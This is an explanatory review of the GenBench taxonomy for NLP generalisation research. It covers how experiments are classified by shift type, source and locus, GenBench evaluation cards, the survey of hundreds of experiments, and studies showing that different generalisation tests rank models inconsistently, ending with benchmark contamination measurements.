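Züfle and colleagues' experiment is also close to the boundary with **multiple loci**. Hupkes and colleagues use that value when a study with a shift in finetuning also compares pretraining procedures, and their example is a comparison of BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Züfle and colleagues tested both, mainly to check that the split was hard for different models. That purpose supports the label they chose, but another labeller could reasonably have chosen "multiple loci".

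Hupkes and colleagues classify *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) under multiple loci. Tu and colleagues varied the pretraining, finetuned every model on MNLI and tested the models on HANS.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
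| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | About 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | About 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Pretraining helped models learn from a few counterexamples in the finetuning data, but it could not replace those counterexamples. Larger models and models pretrained on more text scored higher on HANS. Tu and colleagues removed MNLI pairs in which the second sentence reuses many of the first one's words but does not follow from it. Once they had removed enough of these counterexamples, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

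The number of passes through the finetuning data mattered too. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Varying the number of passes changes φ_tr while the data and the pretrained model stay the same.

The benefit of pretraining also varied between tasks. Tu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, with test sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. The model without pretraining scored 40.6%, and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%.

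An experiment with multiple loci has one data shift between pretraining and finetuning and another between finetuning and testing, so its shift type in the review is always "multiple".

### Experiments that test pretraining

The locus is **pretrain–train** only if the final stage uses an i.i.d. split. This lets researchers test whether pretraining gave the model a useful starting point without also testing how it handles a new shift after finetuning.

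One of Hupkes and colleagues' examples is *Fast Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag and Al-Onaizan, 2016). Freitag and Al-Onaizan took a German–English translation system trained on 3.9 million general sentence pairs and trained it further on 194,000 pairs from TED talks. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | TED talks | News |
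|---|---|---|
| General data only | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| TED talks only | 28.4 | 13.2 |
| Both, combined from the start | 32.4 | 25.0 |
| General data, then two passes over the TED talks | 33.6 | 22.7 |

The system first trained on general data beat the one trained only on TED talks by 5.2 points on TED talks. Continuing the training took 3 hours and 40 minutes, whereas training on the combined data took more than 15 days.

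The news scores instead measure how much of its earlier ability the system lost. The news test data resemble the first stage's data and differ from the second's. The taxonomy therefore counts one shift between the two stages and another between the second stage and the test, so this part of the experiment has multiple loci. Averaging the predictions of the original and adapted systems largely avoided the loss, with scores of 33.3 on TED talks and 25.6 on news.

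Hu and colleagues' experiment with brackets divides in a similar way. They trained models first on an artificial language and then on English web text, and measured how well the models predicted more web text of the same kind. That part fits the pretrain–train definition. The crossing brackets worked best. With them, a one-billion-parameter model predicted text as accurately as a model trained on web text alone, using 33% fewer tokens in total. Training too long on brackets or training on random strings was harmful, so a longer first stage wasn't enough by itself.

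They also tested whether the models preferred "Only Bill would ever complain" to the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". These pairs are not a random sample of web text, so testing on them adds a shift after the second stage and makes the locus multiple.

### Two kinds of pretrain–train experiment

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their pretrain–train category covers two different kinds of experiment. In some, researchers pretrain a model for a general purpose and then finetune it for a different task, as when BERT learns to fill gaps in text and then to judge film reviews. In others, such as Freitag and Al-Onaizan's, the system translates in both stages and only the kind of text changes.

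The BERT case tests whether knowledge from one task is useful for another, and people who want a sentiment classifier don't mind if the model gets worse at filling gaps. In the translation case, however, users may still need the model to translate news well, so a loss on news matters as much as a gain on TED talks.

Hupkes and colleagues point out that the other axes separate many of these cases. The BERT experiment tests generalisation across tasks and involves a label shift, while the translation experiment tests generalisation across domains. Readers can search the GenBench database by these values and the locus together.

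GenBench marks a label shift when finetuning adds new parameters for a task. This rule works less well for models that write every answer as text, such as Google's T5, because they need no new parameters. For such models, the GenBench FAQ says that labellers must check explicitly for a label shift, for instance by making sure that the task's questions did not occur in the pretraining text.

The bracket experiment is hard to classify for another reason. The model predicts the next symbol in both stages, so its objective stays the same, as in the translation study. But moving from brackets to English is hardly a change of domain in the usual sense, and labellers could also call it a change of language or task. If they separately recorded whether the objective stayed the same, they could group this experiment with the translation study and apart from the BERT experiment, without having to settle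 which type of generalisation it tests.

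## How is an experiment reported on an evaluation card, and who does it?

Authors can classify their own experiments and print the result in their paper on a GenBench evaluation card, a small table with one row for each of the five axes. The card has 22 boxes, and authors put a symbol in each box that applies. Hupkes and colleagues compare it to two earlier kinds of documentation, Mitchell and colleagues' 2019 model cards for trained models and Gebru and colleagues' datasheets for datasets. Both of those run to a page or more of prose.

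### The card and its generator

The card is a table in which each experiment in a paper gets its own symbol, such as a circle or a triangle. Authors can generate it with a form on the GenBench website, where they tick the boxes for each experiment and receive code for LaTeX, the typesetting system that most NLP researchers use. The card comes in one-column and two-column versions and can go in the paper's appendix. It lets readers quickly see which kinds of generalisation test the paper contains.

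Unlike the coding in Hupkes and colleagues' review, the card has no box for "multiple shifts" or "multiple loci". If an experiment has two shifts, researchers enter its symbol twice in the same row. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment, marked with a triangle, in which researchers finetune several pretrained models and then test them in another language. The change of language is a covariate shift between finetuning and test data. Because the researchers also compare pretrained models, they are studying a label shift between pretraining and finetuning. The triangle therefore appears under both "covariate" and "label", and under both "finetune train–test" and "pretrain–train".

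In the review, the same experiment would be "multiple" on both axes, so the card preserves more detail. But the card doesn't link the marks, so a reader can't tell from the triangles alone which shift falls between which stages. An experiment with two covariate shifts would have one mark in the shift-type row and two in the locus row. A sentence in the caption would solve both problems.

The closest thing to instructions for filling in a card is GenBench's FAQ for people who submit papers to the project's database. Its rules are easy to apply to cards. Each experiment has one motive. A paper needs a second database entry, or a second symbol on a card, only if it contains experiments with different values on at least one axis. Running the same experiment on several tasks doesn't count.

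### Three experiments on one card

Suppose a paper reports three experiments, each with its own symbol on the card:

- ○ BERT, finetuned on MNLI and tested on HANS
- △ a network trained from scratch on COGS
- □ a large language model prompted with questions from a public benchmark

| Row of the card | ○ goes under | △ goes under | □ goes under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic | Cognitive | Practical |
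| Generalisation type | Robustness | Compositional | Across tasks |
| Shift type | Covariate | Covariate | Assumed |
| Shift source | Generated shift | Fully generated | Naturally occurring |
| Shift locus | Finetune train–test | Train–test | Pretrain–test |

### BERT on HANS

McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn what their developers intend, so the motive is **intrinsic**. The type is **robustness**, because HANS exposes rules of thumb that happened to work on MNLI.

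The shift is **covariate**, since a pair of sentences should get the same answer in both datasets. MNLI has three answers (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither), while HANS has only "yes" and "no". But the two sets of answers agree once the last two MNLI answers are counted as "no", as McCoy and colleagues did.

The source is a **generated shift**, because HANS comes from templates and MNLI counts as existing text. "Existing" is a slightly loose description of MNLI, since crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, but the FAQ's rule on preprocessing suggests that the corpus still counts as "natural". Under that rule, a corpus stays natural unless researchers altered it for the generalisation experiment, and the people who wrote MNLI's sentences were not preparing a test of word overlap.

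The locus is **finetune train–test**. BERT also went through an earlier change, from filling gaps in text to judging inferences, and finetuning added new parameters for the new answers. GenBench counts such a change as a label shift, but the circle should not appear under "label" and "pretrain–train", because an experiment with a single pretrained model does not test that step. Tu and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa on HANS, so they would need the extra marks. The special symbols for hidden words in BERT's pretraining data don't need another covariate mark, because the FAQ's instructions are to ignore them.

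A card for the whole HANS paper would need more symbols. McCoy and colleagues also tested three older models trained only on MNLI, for which the locus is train–test. Their attempted fix is harder to classify because it added template sentences to the MNLI training data. "Generated shift" fits better than "fully generated", because MNLI still supplied over 90% of the training pairs.

### A network trained on COGS

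Four of the five marks are straightforward. The type is **compositional**, including for the three gaps that Kim and Linzen call structural, because the network has to produce the right formula for each sentence. The shift is **covariate** because a single known rule determines the formula for every sentence. The data are **fully generated**, and the locus is **train–test** because there is no pretraining.

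The motive is less certain. Hupkes and colleagues describe research on compositional generalisation as often primarily cognitive, but they also use it to illustrate the intrinsic motive, since some researchers assume that a model can't understand language correctly without capturing its compositional structure. "Cognitive" is a reasonable choice for Kim and Linzen, who discuss what people can do with the same kinds of sentence. If another team used COGS just to find a better network, its motive would be practical. Authors who fill in their own card know why they ran the experiment, which an outside labeller has to infer from the text.

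COGS tests 21 kinds of gap, but all of them have the same values on the five axes, so they share one triangle on the card. The card therefore doesn't distinguish the 18 gaps that involve known words in new positions from the three that involve new sentence patterns, although networks did far worse on those three. The card also has no place for the networks' scores of 96% or more on the i.i.d. test, because every box in the shift-type row is for a kind of shift.

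If a team repeats the experiment with the pretrained model T5, the locus changes to finetune train–test and the other marks stay the same. To also study the step from pretraining to finetuning, the team would have to check explicitly for a label shift, because T5 needs no new parameters for the task.

### A large model prompted on a public benchmark

A company might give MNLI questions to a commercial language model, without worked examples, because it wants to use the model to compare contract clauses. Its motive would be **practical**. The generalisation type would be **across tasks**, since the model learned mainly by predicting text and now has to judge inferences.

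The shift type is **assumed** because the company can't inspect the model's training data; only the developer could. MNLI has been online for years, so its questions and answers may be in that data.

The best available mark for the source is **naturally occurring**, which Hupkes and colleagues use for tests across tasks if all the text involved is natural. This is the least certain mark on the card, because the company knows where MNLI came from but not what the developer trained on, which could include a lot of machine-written text. The source row has no "assumed" box for cases like this.

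The locus is **pretrain–test**, because the company doesn't train the model further. But developers of commercial models usually train them to follow instructions after pretraining. If that training included inference questions, "finetune train–test" might describe the experiment better. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that experiments increasingly involve more than three data distributions and say the taxonomy could be extended to cover them, but the card has no boxes for further stages yet.

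Ticking "assumed" is useful to readers because it shows that nobody verified the shift. Authors may find this awkward to admit, and they could often tick "covariate" instead on the grounds that researchers commonly assume covariate shift. In the review, a second annotator checked each label, but a card gets no comparable check unless peer reviewers do it.

### Checking a printed card

Züfle and colleagues printed a card in the appendix of their hate-speech paper, which they presented at the first GenBench workshop. They marked one experiment's motivation as intrinsic, its generalisation type as robustness, its shift type as covariate, its shift source as partitioned natural and its shift locus as finetune train–test.

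Most of these marks are justified. The data are partitioned natural because the posts are real and the researchers chose how to divide them. The creators of both datasets searched for posts using lists of hateful keywords, but they did this to collect enough hate speech, not to test generalisation, so the posts still count as natural text under the FAQ's rule. "Covariate" is right because the split depends on a model's representation of each post's text, and moving a post to the other side doesn't change its label. "Robustness" also fits well, since Hupkes and colleagues discuss deliberately difficult splits under that heading.

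The motive is more debatable. Züfle and colleagues begin with the need for dependable hate-speech detection on social media, and they recommend that developers use such splits when building models. Given these stated aims, "practical" would be at least as good a label as "intrinsic". The argument for "intrinsic" is that the experiment is designed to find blind spots in what the models have learned, not to estimate their performance in use.

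The single locus mark is defensible but borderline, because the experiment compares four pretrained models. One of them, HateBERT, is BERT further pretrained on abusive Reddit posts, and one of the two datasets also came from Reddit. A team interested in whether that pretraining helps would have added marks under "label" and "pretrain–train".

Other workshop papers would be harder to put on a card. In the opening paper of *GenBench* (2023), the first workshop's proceedings, Saini, Pal and colleagues studied programs that extract facts from news sentences, such as who founded which company. Earlier evaluations had left out sentences that contain no such facts. When the researchers included them, the F1 scores of nine leading programs fell by roughly 10–15% on one dataset and 6–14% on another. The test was more realistic, but the researchers had also adapted the programs to handle the new sentences.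 If sentences without facts were equally common in the training and test data, there was no shift to mark on the card.

Kush Dubey's experiment in *GenBench* (2024) shows a different limitation. Dubey added a new layer to each model before finetuning, which implies a label shift, and drew the labelled and test examples at random from the same pool, so the locus is pretrain–train. The models with extra pretraining on the test texts would therefore get the same marks on the card as those with extra pretraining on separate texts, although the experiment was designed to compare them.

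### Who uses the card?

Anyone can use the generator through GenBench's home page, but the most natural place for cards to appear is at GenBench's workshops. The first was held in Singapore in December 2023, alongside EMNLP, a large NLP conference. According to its proceedings, it accepted 11 full papers in the main track and 7 in a "collaborative benchmarking" track for new generalisation tests. The second, in Miami in November 2024, accepted 11 in the main track and 2 in the benchmarking track, which had narrowed to large language models.

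Neither GenBench's 2023 call for papers nor the one from GenBench (2024) mentions the evaluation card, though both direct authors to further instructions on the website. The 2023 call did ask contributors of new tests to describe their data, how they prepared the model and how they scored it.

The 2023 call cites the taxonomy paper for the claim that NLP has no common standards for evaluating generalisation. Citing the paper therefore doesn't imply using the card, even within the project. A citation count would include researchers who only needed a reference for the importance of generalisation and others who borrowed a definition, so it would not show how many had classified their own experiments.

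Züfle and colleagues did classify theirs, but one of them, Verna Dankers, co-wrote the taxonomy and helped organise both workshops. Their card is evidence that the format works for a real paper, but much weaker evidence that people outside the project want to use it.

GenBench's card has evidently not become a standard reference for people who work on evaluation reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own reporting system with fifteen earlier ones, including model cards, datasheets and several kinds of card for benchmarks and audits, but not GenBench's.

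The workshops may have stopped too. In October 2025, just before that year's EMNLP, GenBench's workshop page still showed the 2024 edition. The page may have been out of date, but organisers would normally have been advertising a third workshop by then.

### Cards that record how a score was produced

Two newer projects have almost the same name but a different purpose. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed "Evaluation Disclosure Cards" in response to what they saw as poor reproducibility, accessibility and governance in the reporting of evaluations. The "Evaluation Cards" that Reuel and colleagues describe come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. Both mainly concern how a test is reported, whereas a GenBench card describes the relation between an experiment's data sets.

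The coalition's cards are also built differently, with software collecting published results and creating the records automatically. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms authors must fill in by hand create extra work, and that researchers have not widely adopted them. For each score, their software identifies the benchmark, its family, any larger collection it belongs to, the part of it that the score covers, and the measure used. It then reports whether anyone could re-run the test from the published settings, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree.

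Reuel and colleagues examined published scores for 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, was missing for 93.9%. These settings can affect a score. For example, a model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning may never give its answer.

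Developers' own reports were the least complete. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside party had reported on, the developers' records contained, on average, none of the required settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6%. Independent confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of all pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had used the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set.

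These percentages describe the EvalEval Coalition's records, which may lack a setting that the developer published but the software did not capture. They also vary between versions of the data. The coalition's website covers a larger collection of 134,652 scores, 78% of which have at least one undisclosed setting. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that reporting has improved, because the coalition may have added better-documented results or changed the list of settings it looks for. Its user guide advises readers to cite the date of any figure because the numbers change.

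| Question about a result | GenBench card | EvalEval's Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the researchers run the test? | One of four motives | The benchmark's goals, if documented |
| How do the test data differ from the training data? | Shift type, source and locus | No direct equivalent, though the underlying framework covers contamination and held-out data |
| Which settings produced the answers? | Not recorded | Temperature, answer length and others, if published |
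| Who reported the score? | Not recorded | The developer or an outside party |
| What was the score, and on which part of the benchmark? | Not recorded | The score, with the part and the measure |

For the company that prompts a commercial model with MNLI questions, the GenBench card would show that nobody had checked whether the questions were new to the model, while the coalition's card would show whether another team could repeat the test with the same settings. A missing check or an unrepeatable test could each make the score misleading, and fixing one would not fix the other.

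For COGS, the coalition's format allows separate scores for the eighteen easier gaps and the three harder ones, which share a single triangle on the GenBench card. But the GenBench card shows that the network had no pretraining, and without that information a reader couldn't know that the sentence patterns were new to the network.

Neither card would show how widely BERT's HANS scores vary between training runs. The GenBench card has no row for random seeds, the numbers researchers use to control chance events in training, and the coalition's reproducibility check does not require them. To judge whether a HANS score is typical, a reader has to check the paper for the number of training runs and the spread of their results.

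## What did the authors find when they classified hundreds of experiments?

Hupkes and colleagues used their taxonomy to classify 619 experiments from 449 NLP papers. The most common motive was practical, and only 3% of the experiments were about fairness. Most experiments tested a covariate shift, usually between training or finetuning data and test data. Researchers who tested the same type of generalisation often used very different kinds of data. At the time, hardly anyone had checked whether such experiments lead to the same conclusions, and the few studies that have compared them suggest that they often don't.

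### How the review worked

Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology for papers with "generalise" or "generalisation" in the title or abstract, in British or American spelling. After reading the titles and abstracts, they removed papers that relied on random splits or used the word in another sense, such as calling a new method a generalisation of an old one. They also excluded research that combines text with other media, such as images, and research that examines a model's internal representations without testing its behaviour. The search returned more than 1,200 papers from the previous five years alone, so they must have excluded well over half.

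One annotator labelled each remaining paper on every axis, and a second checked the labels. The two discussed any disagreement and called in a third person if they couldn't settle it. When a paper contained experiments with different values on an axis, the annotators recorded those experiments separately, which is why there are more experiments than papers.

Checking another annotator's labels is a weaker safeguard than labelling the paper independently, because a checker may let a plausible label stand. In the preprint's account of the procedure, Hupkes and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed. The annotators were also the taxonomy's authors, so the review does not show whether outsiders would apply the labels the same way. These weaknesses matter most for motive and generalisation type, where two readers can reasonably differ. Differences in labelling could easily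 produce a small gap between two categories, but probably not one as wide as the gap between practical and fairness motives.

All these figures come from the last preprint and shouldn't be combined with those in the journal article, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, which covers over 700 experiments and describes the survey as "evolving".

### The main counts

| Axis | Most common | Least common |
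|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, by a wide margin, followed by intrinsic and cognitive | Fairness and inclusivity (3%) |
| Generalisation type | Across domains (over 30%), followed by robustness, across tasks and compositional | Structural and across languages |
| Shift type | Covariate, by a wide margin | All the others, although assumed shifts were fairly numerous |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring (almost half), followed by generated shifts and partitioned natural data | Fully generated (11%) |
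| Shift locus | Train–test and finetune train–test, which together form the majority | Pretrain–test and multiple loci |

If the percentages refer to experiments, 3% is about 19 of them and 11% is about 68.

Some of the low counts partly reflect the search terms. Researchers who work across languages often write "transfer" where others write "generalisation", and Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed such papers. They say something similar about work on fairness. Papers on grammar may also be missing, because many of them test whether a model has learned a structure at all, not whether it can extend it to new cases. Even so, Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the shortage of cross-lingual work is real and reflects the field's focus on English. They recommend more research on both cross-lingual generalisation and fairness. The counts can't show how large either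 shortage is, because they only cover work that its authors described as generalisation.

The count for covariate shift is high partly because the annotators treated a change of domain as a covariate shift by default. Studies of generalisation across domains are the largest group on the type axis, so this assumption affects a large share of the total. The count is better evidence of what researchers usually try to vary than of what changed in their data.

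Hupkes and colleagues analysed trends over only the last five years because they had found few papers from before 2018. The mix of motives stayed fairly stable. The shares of pretrain–test experiments and of experiments with multiple loci both grew from a low level. So did the share of assumed shifts. Hupkes and colleagues regard this last increase as a move in the wrong direction and attribute it mainly to very large training corpora that are hard or impossible to inspect.

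These trends describe a period that ended about four years ago. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) charts the project's data for papers from 2015 to 2022. Prompting a pretrained model has since become an ordinary way to run an NLP experiment, so a new count would probably find many more pretrain–test experiments.

### When the motive and the data don't match

Hupkes and colleagues also looked at which values tend to occur together. Researchers mostly tested compositional generalisation on fully generated data such as SCAN, the small language of commands. They hardly ever used such data to test robustness or generalisation across tasks or languages, and usually used existing text instead. Structural generalisation was the only type tested with all four sources.

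Surprisingly, the most common motive for the compositional tests was practical, though many papers cited human cognition. Hupkes and colleagues object that there is little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks. If they are right, a team that wants a better translation system has little reason to start with an artificial language.

The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because "practical" is a broad label. Hupkes and colleagues also apply it to papers that test which techniques raise the score on a compositional benchmark. Such papers may not be aimed at any particular application, and artificial data suit their purpose well. The objection applies fully only to papers that claim a benefit for real systems.

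They raise a related concern about practical research in general. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used either partitioned natural data or fully generated data, and it is doubtful how much these studies can reveal about models in use. But the figure combines two very different cases. Søgaard and colleagues found that scores on a test set of the longest texts predicted scores on fresh text better than scores on a random split did, so partitioning a corpus can serve a practical purpose. Fully generated data are harder to justify on practical grounds.

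The vast majority of cognitive studies used the train–test locus, where the model has no training before the experiment. This is a problem for comparisons with adults, who bring a lifetime of language experience over which the experimenter has almost no control. Hupkes and colleagues therefore think adults are more like pretrained models. In Lake and Baroni's comparison, for example, someone who learns "to dax" and then understands "dax twice" already knows thousands of verbs, while their networks had learned only the few in SCAN. A failure on SCAN shows that the network needs more evidence than a person who already knows a language, but not that it learns less efficiently over a lifetime.

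Some empty combinations are only weak evidence of a link between categories, because the categories themselves are rare. GenBench notes beside its online charts that structural experiments are "never about fairness", but the preprint's data included only about 19 fairness experiments, and structural generalisation was one of the two rarest types. Even if motive and type were unrelated, we would expect at most three structural experiments about fairness.

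### Does a better SCAN score mean better translation?

Hupkes and colleagues wanted more studies that directly compare different experimental designs. They knew of very few, and cite one example: *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021), which examines whether changes that help a model on SCAN also help it translate.

Chaabouni and colleagues started from the finding that convolutional networks, which combine each word with its close neighbours, did much better than Transformers on new uses of "jump". An earlier study had reported 69.2% for a convolutional network, while the standard Transformer scored 3.4%. The researchers therefore gave the Transformer some of the convolutional network's features. They first added a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 in each layer that controls how much information from other words passes through.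 They then combined the gate with three ways of favouring nearby words and tested each version on translation.

| Version of the Transformer | SCAN, new uses of "jump" | German to English (BLEU) | English to and from Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.4% | 34.64 | Baseline |
| With the gate | 17.2% | 34.28 | Similar, but worse from Nepali to English |
| Gate, with convolutions in place of attention | 25.7% | 33.44 | Better in one direction, worse in at least two |
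| Gate, with a fixed limit on distance | 33.6% | 34.32 | Worse in all four directions |
| Gate, with a learned preference for certain distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | Better in all four directions |

All four changes helped on SCAN, but three of them made German–English translation slightly worse, and the gain from the fourth was too small to be statistically significant. The contrast was clearest for the version with a fixed distance limit, which scored about ten times as high as the standard model on SCAN but did worse in every translation direction on Nepali and Sinhala, for which there is little training data.

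The last version did improve on Nepali and Sinhala, by between 3.6% and 13.1%, but these are relative gains on very low scores. The largest was from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU, and translations at either score are poor.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a SCAN-like test from real European Parliament sentences. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, each of eight chosen nouns appeared with only one adjective, so "response" occurred with "specific", which follows the noun in French, but never with "new", which precedes it. The 659 test sentences contained the missing combinations. The last version included both the right noun and adjective 14% more often than the standard Transformer, again in relative terms. The standard model tended to drop the adjective or replace it with a synonym that kept the word order from training.

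The measure is rough because it ignores word order and counts a good synonym as an error. Still, the result suggests that the ability SCAN tests can be useful in real translation when the new text differs from the training data in a similar way. Chaabouni and colleagues had first checked that this version did no harm on German–English, and they advise others to make the same kind of check. A SCAN score alone would not have been enough to choose the right version. The standard errors on SCAN were also large, at 9.5 points for the two best versions, so the order of those two on SCAN is uncertain.

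### Do compositional tests rank models alike?

Sun and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, were generated from rules. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions written by people, which the model must turn into database queries. Some splits were random, and the others tested new combinations, new patterns or greater length.

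This table gives accuracy on four of the compositional splits. T5 and BART are pretrained, and the other models were trained from scratch. Neural-BTG is designed specifically for compositional tasks.

| Model | COGS | SCAN, new uses of "jump" | GeoQuery, new query patterns | Spider, new query patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 95.0% | 91.0% | 39.6% |
| BART | 78.6% | 0.4% | 77.1% | 21.6% |
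| Transformer | 56.1% | 0.1% | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent network, one direction | 21.3% | 0.4% | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Recurrent network, both directions | 14.8% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 2.2% |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 1.9% |

BART came a strong second on three of the splits but failed almost completely on the "jump" test. Someone who had used only SCAN might have concluded that BART can't recombine known parts, but they would have concluded that it does this well if they had used only COGS.

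To compare rankings, Sun and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau). For every pair of models, it considers whether two tests agree on which one is better. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs on which the tests agree and D is the number on which they disagree. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The average across all pairs of splits was 0.22, which means that two tests agreed on roughly 61% of the model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Random variation in training accounts for some of the disagreement. When Sun and colleagues compared a split with itself across different training runs, the average was only 0.76, so they counted 0.7 or above as high agreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached that level. In five of those ten, one of the splits was an ordinary random split, so the compositional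 test ranked the models much as an i.i.d. test would.

Sun and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the low agreement:

- **Who wrote the data.** Splits of the human-written datasets agreed fairly well with one another, at 0.54. Splits of the rule-based datasets agreed at 0.22 among themselves and 0.19 with the human-written ones.
- **What the split tests.** Splits of the same dataset that tested different things agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits of different datasets that tested the same thing (0.32). For tests of greater length, average agreement between datasets was only 0.16.
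- **Which words appear.** Replacing some words with invented ones sharply lowered the scores of the pretrained models but not those of the others. Agreement between the original and altered versions ranged from 0.23 on SCAN to 0.69 on GeoQuery.

These results give some support to the taxonomy's source axis, since it makes a difference whether people or rules produced the data. But they are also a reason for caution about the type axis, because experiments with the same labels are similar in design but may still give different results. All the length tests would be labelled "compositional", and most would also be covariate shifts, yet they ranked the models in quite different orders.

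Six models is a small sample for comparing rankings, and some of the rankings mean very little. On the "jump" test, five of the six models scored below 1%, so their order is largely chance. Sun and colleagues checked whether unusually hard or easy tests explained the low agreement and found almost no correlation between average score and agreement (r = 0.026). A linear correlation could miss an effect at both extremes, but they saw no such pattern in their plot either. SCAN does pull the average down. Anyone choosing a model to answer database questions would learn more from GeoQuery than from SCAN.

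### Do results carry over between other tests?

The same problem appears outside compositional research. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) studis natural language inference, the task behind MNLI and HANS. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues finetuned two families of openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. They then tested each model on seven other datasets. The scores below are for the largest model in each family after finetuning on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing would score 50%.

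| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the finetuning data) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are almost equally good on SNLI. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, which comes from science questions, but OLMo2 leads by 20 points on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. A researcher who tested them only on SciTail would miss this reversal. According to Boglioni and colleagues, most studies of generalisation use a single out-of-distribution test set per task.

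Comparing finished models has a drawback, because a model that is better overall will tend to score higher on every test. That can make two tests appear to measure the same thing when they don't. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through its finetuning and measured its scores at many points along the way. At each point they calculated

e = s_out − f(s_in)

Here s_in is the score on the finetuning dataset's own test data, s_out is the score on another test set, and f predicts the second score from the first. The remainder e is how much better or worse the model did than expected at that stage. If two tests measure the same ability, their remainders should rise and fall together.

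For some pairs of tests, the remainders rose together, but for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern across model families, model sizes or the two finetuning datasets.

Part of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT scored close to chance on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, and small changes in a score near chance don't reflect an ability that would also affect scores on other tests. The study also covers only one task and very small finetuning sets, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test data. However, the differences in the table don't depend on the correlation method, and several are too large to ignore.

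More tests help only if they are informative. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, conclude that some out-of-domain tests reveal little about robustness. They still found large gaps using two more targeted methods: checklists, which test one ability at a time, and contrast sets, which make small edits to an example that usually change its correct answer. Larger models did not close these gaps. A team that can run only a few tests would therefore do better to choose ones that can expose different failures than to add another dataset from a new domain.

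## Does the taxonomy still work when nobody can inspect the training data?

The axes for shift type, source and locus all describe how two datasets are related, so researchers need to know something about both. For most leading language models, they know only the test data. The developer keeps the training data secret, and it is too large for anyone to read and may contain the test data.

Researchers usually test these models by prompting them. In the review by Hupkes and colleagues, most assumed shifts, meaning shifts that nobody has checked, occurred in experiments like these, which have a pretrain–test locus. Researchers who finetune a model can at least compare the test data with the finetuning data, but those who only prompt it have just the pretraining data to compare.

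The label "assumed" accurately describes what the researchers know, but it gives readers little information about the experiment. Suppose one team prompts a commercial model with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that has been online for years, and another team uses questions it wrote last week. If neither team gives reasons to believe there is a shift, both experiments are labelled "assumed" and "pretrain–test", even though the model may have memorised the answers to MMLU but not to the new questions. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell a general ability from memorised examples or shortcuts when the training data are unknown.

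Researchers have tried several ways to replace the assumption with evidence.

### Searching open corpora

Some large collections of training text are public, and anyone with enough computing power can search them for test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of web text and looked for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated the share that occurs in the corpus:

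η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings in the item)

They called an item "dirty" if η was 80% or more. These are the percentages of dirty items in three of the corpora:

| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
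| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| SiQA (social situations) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
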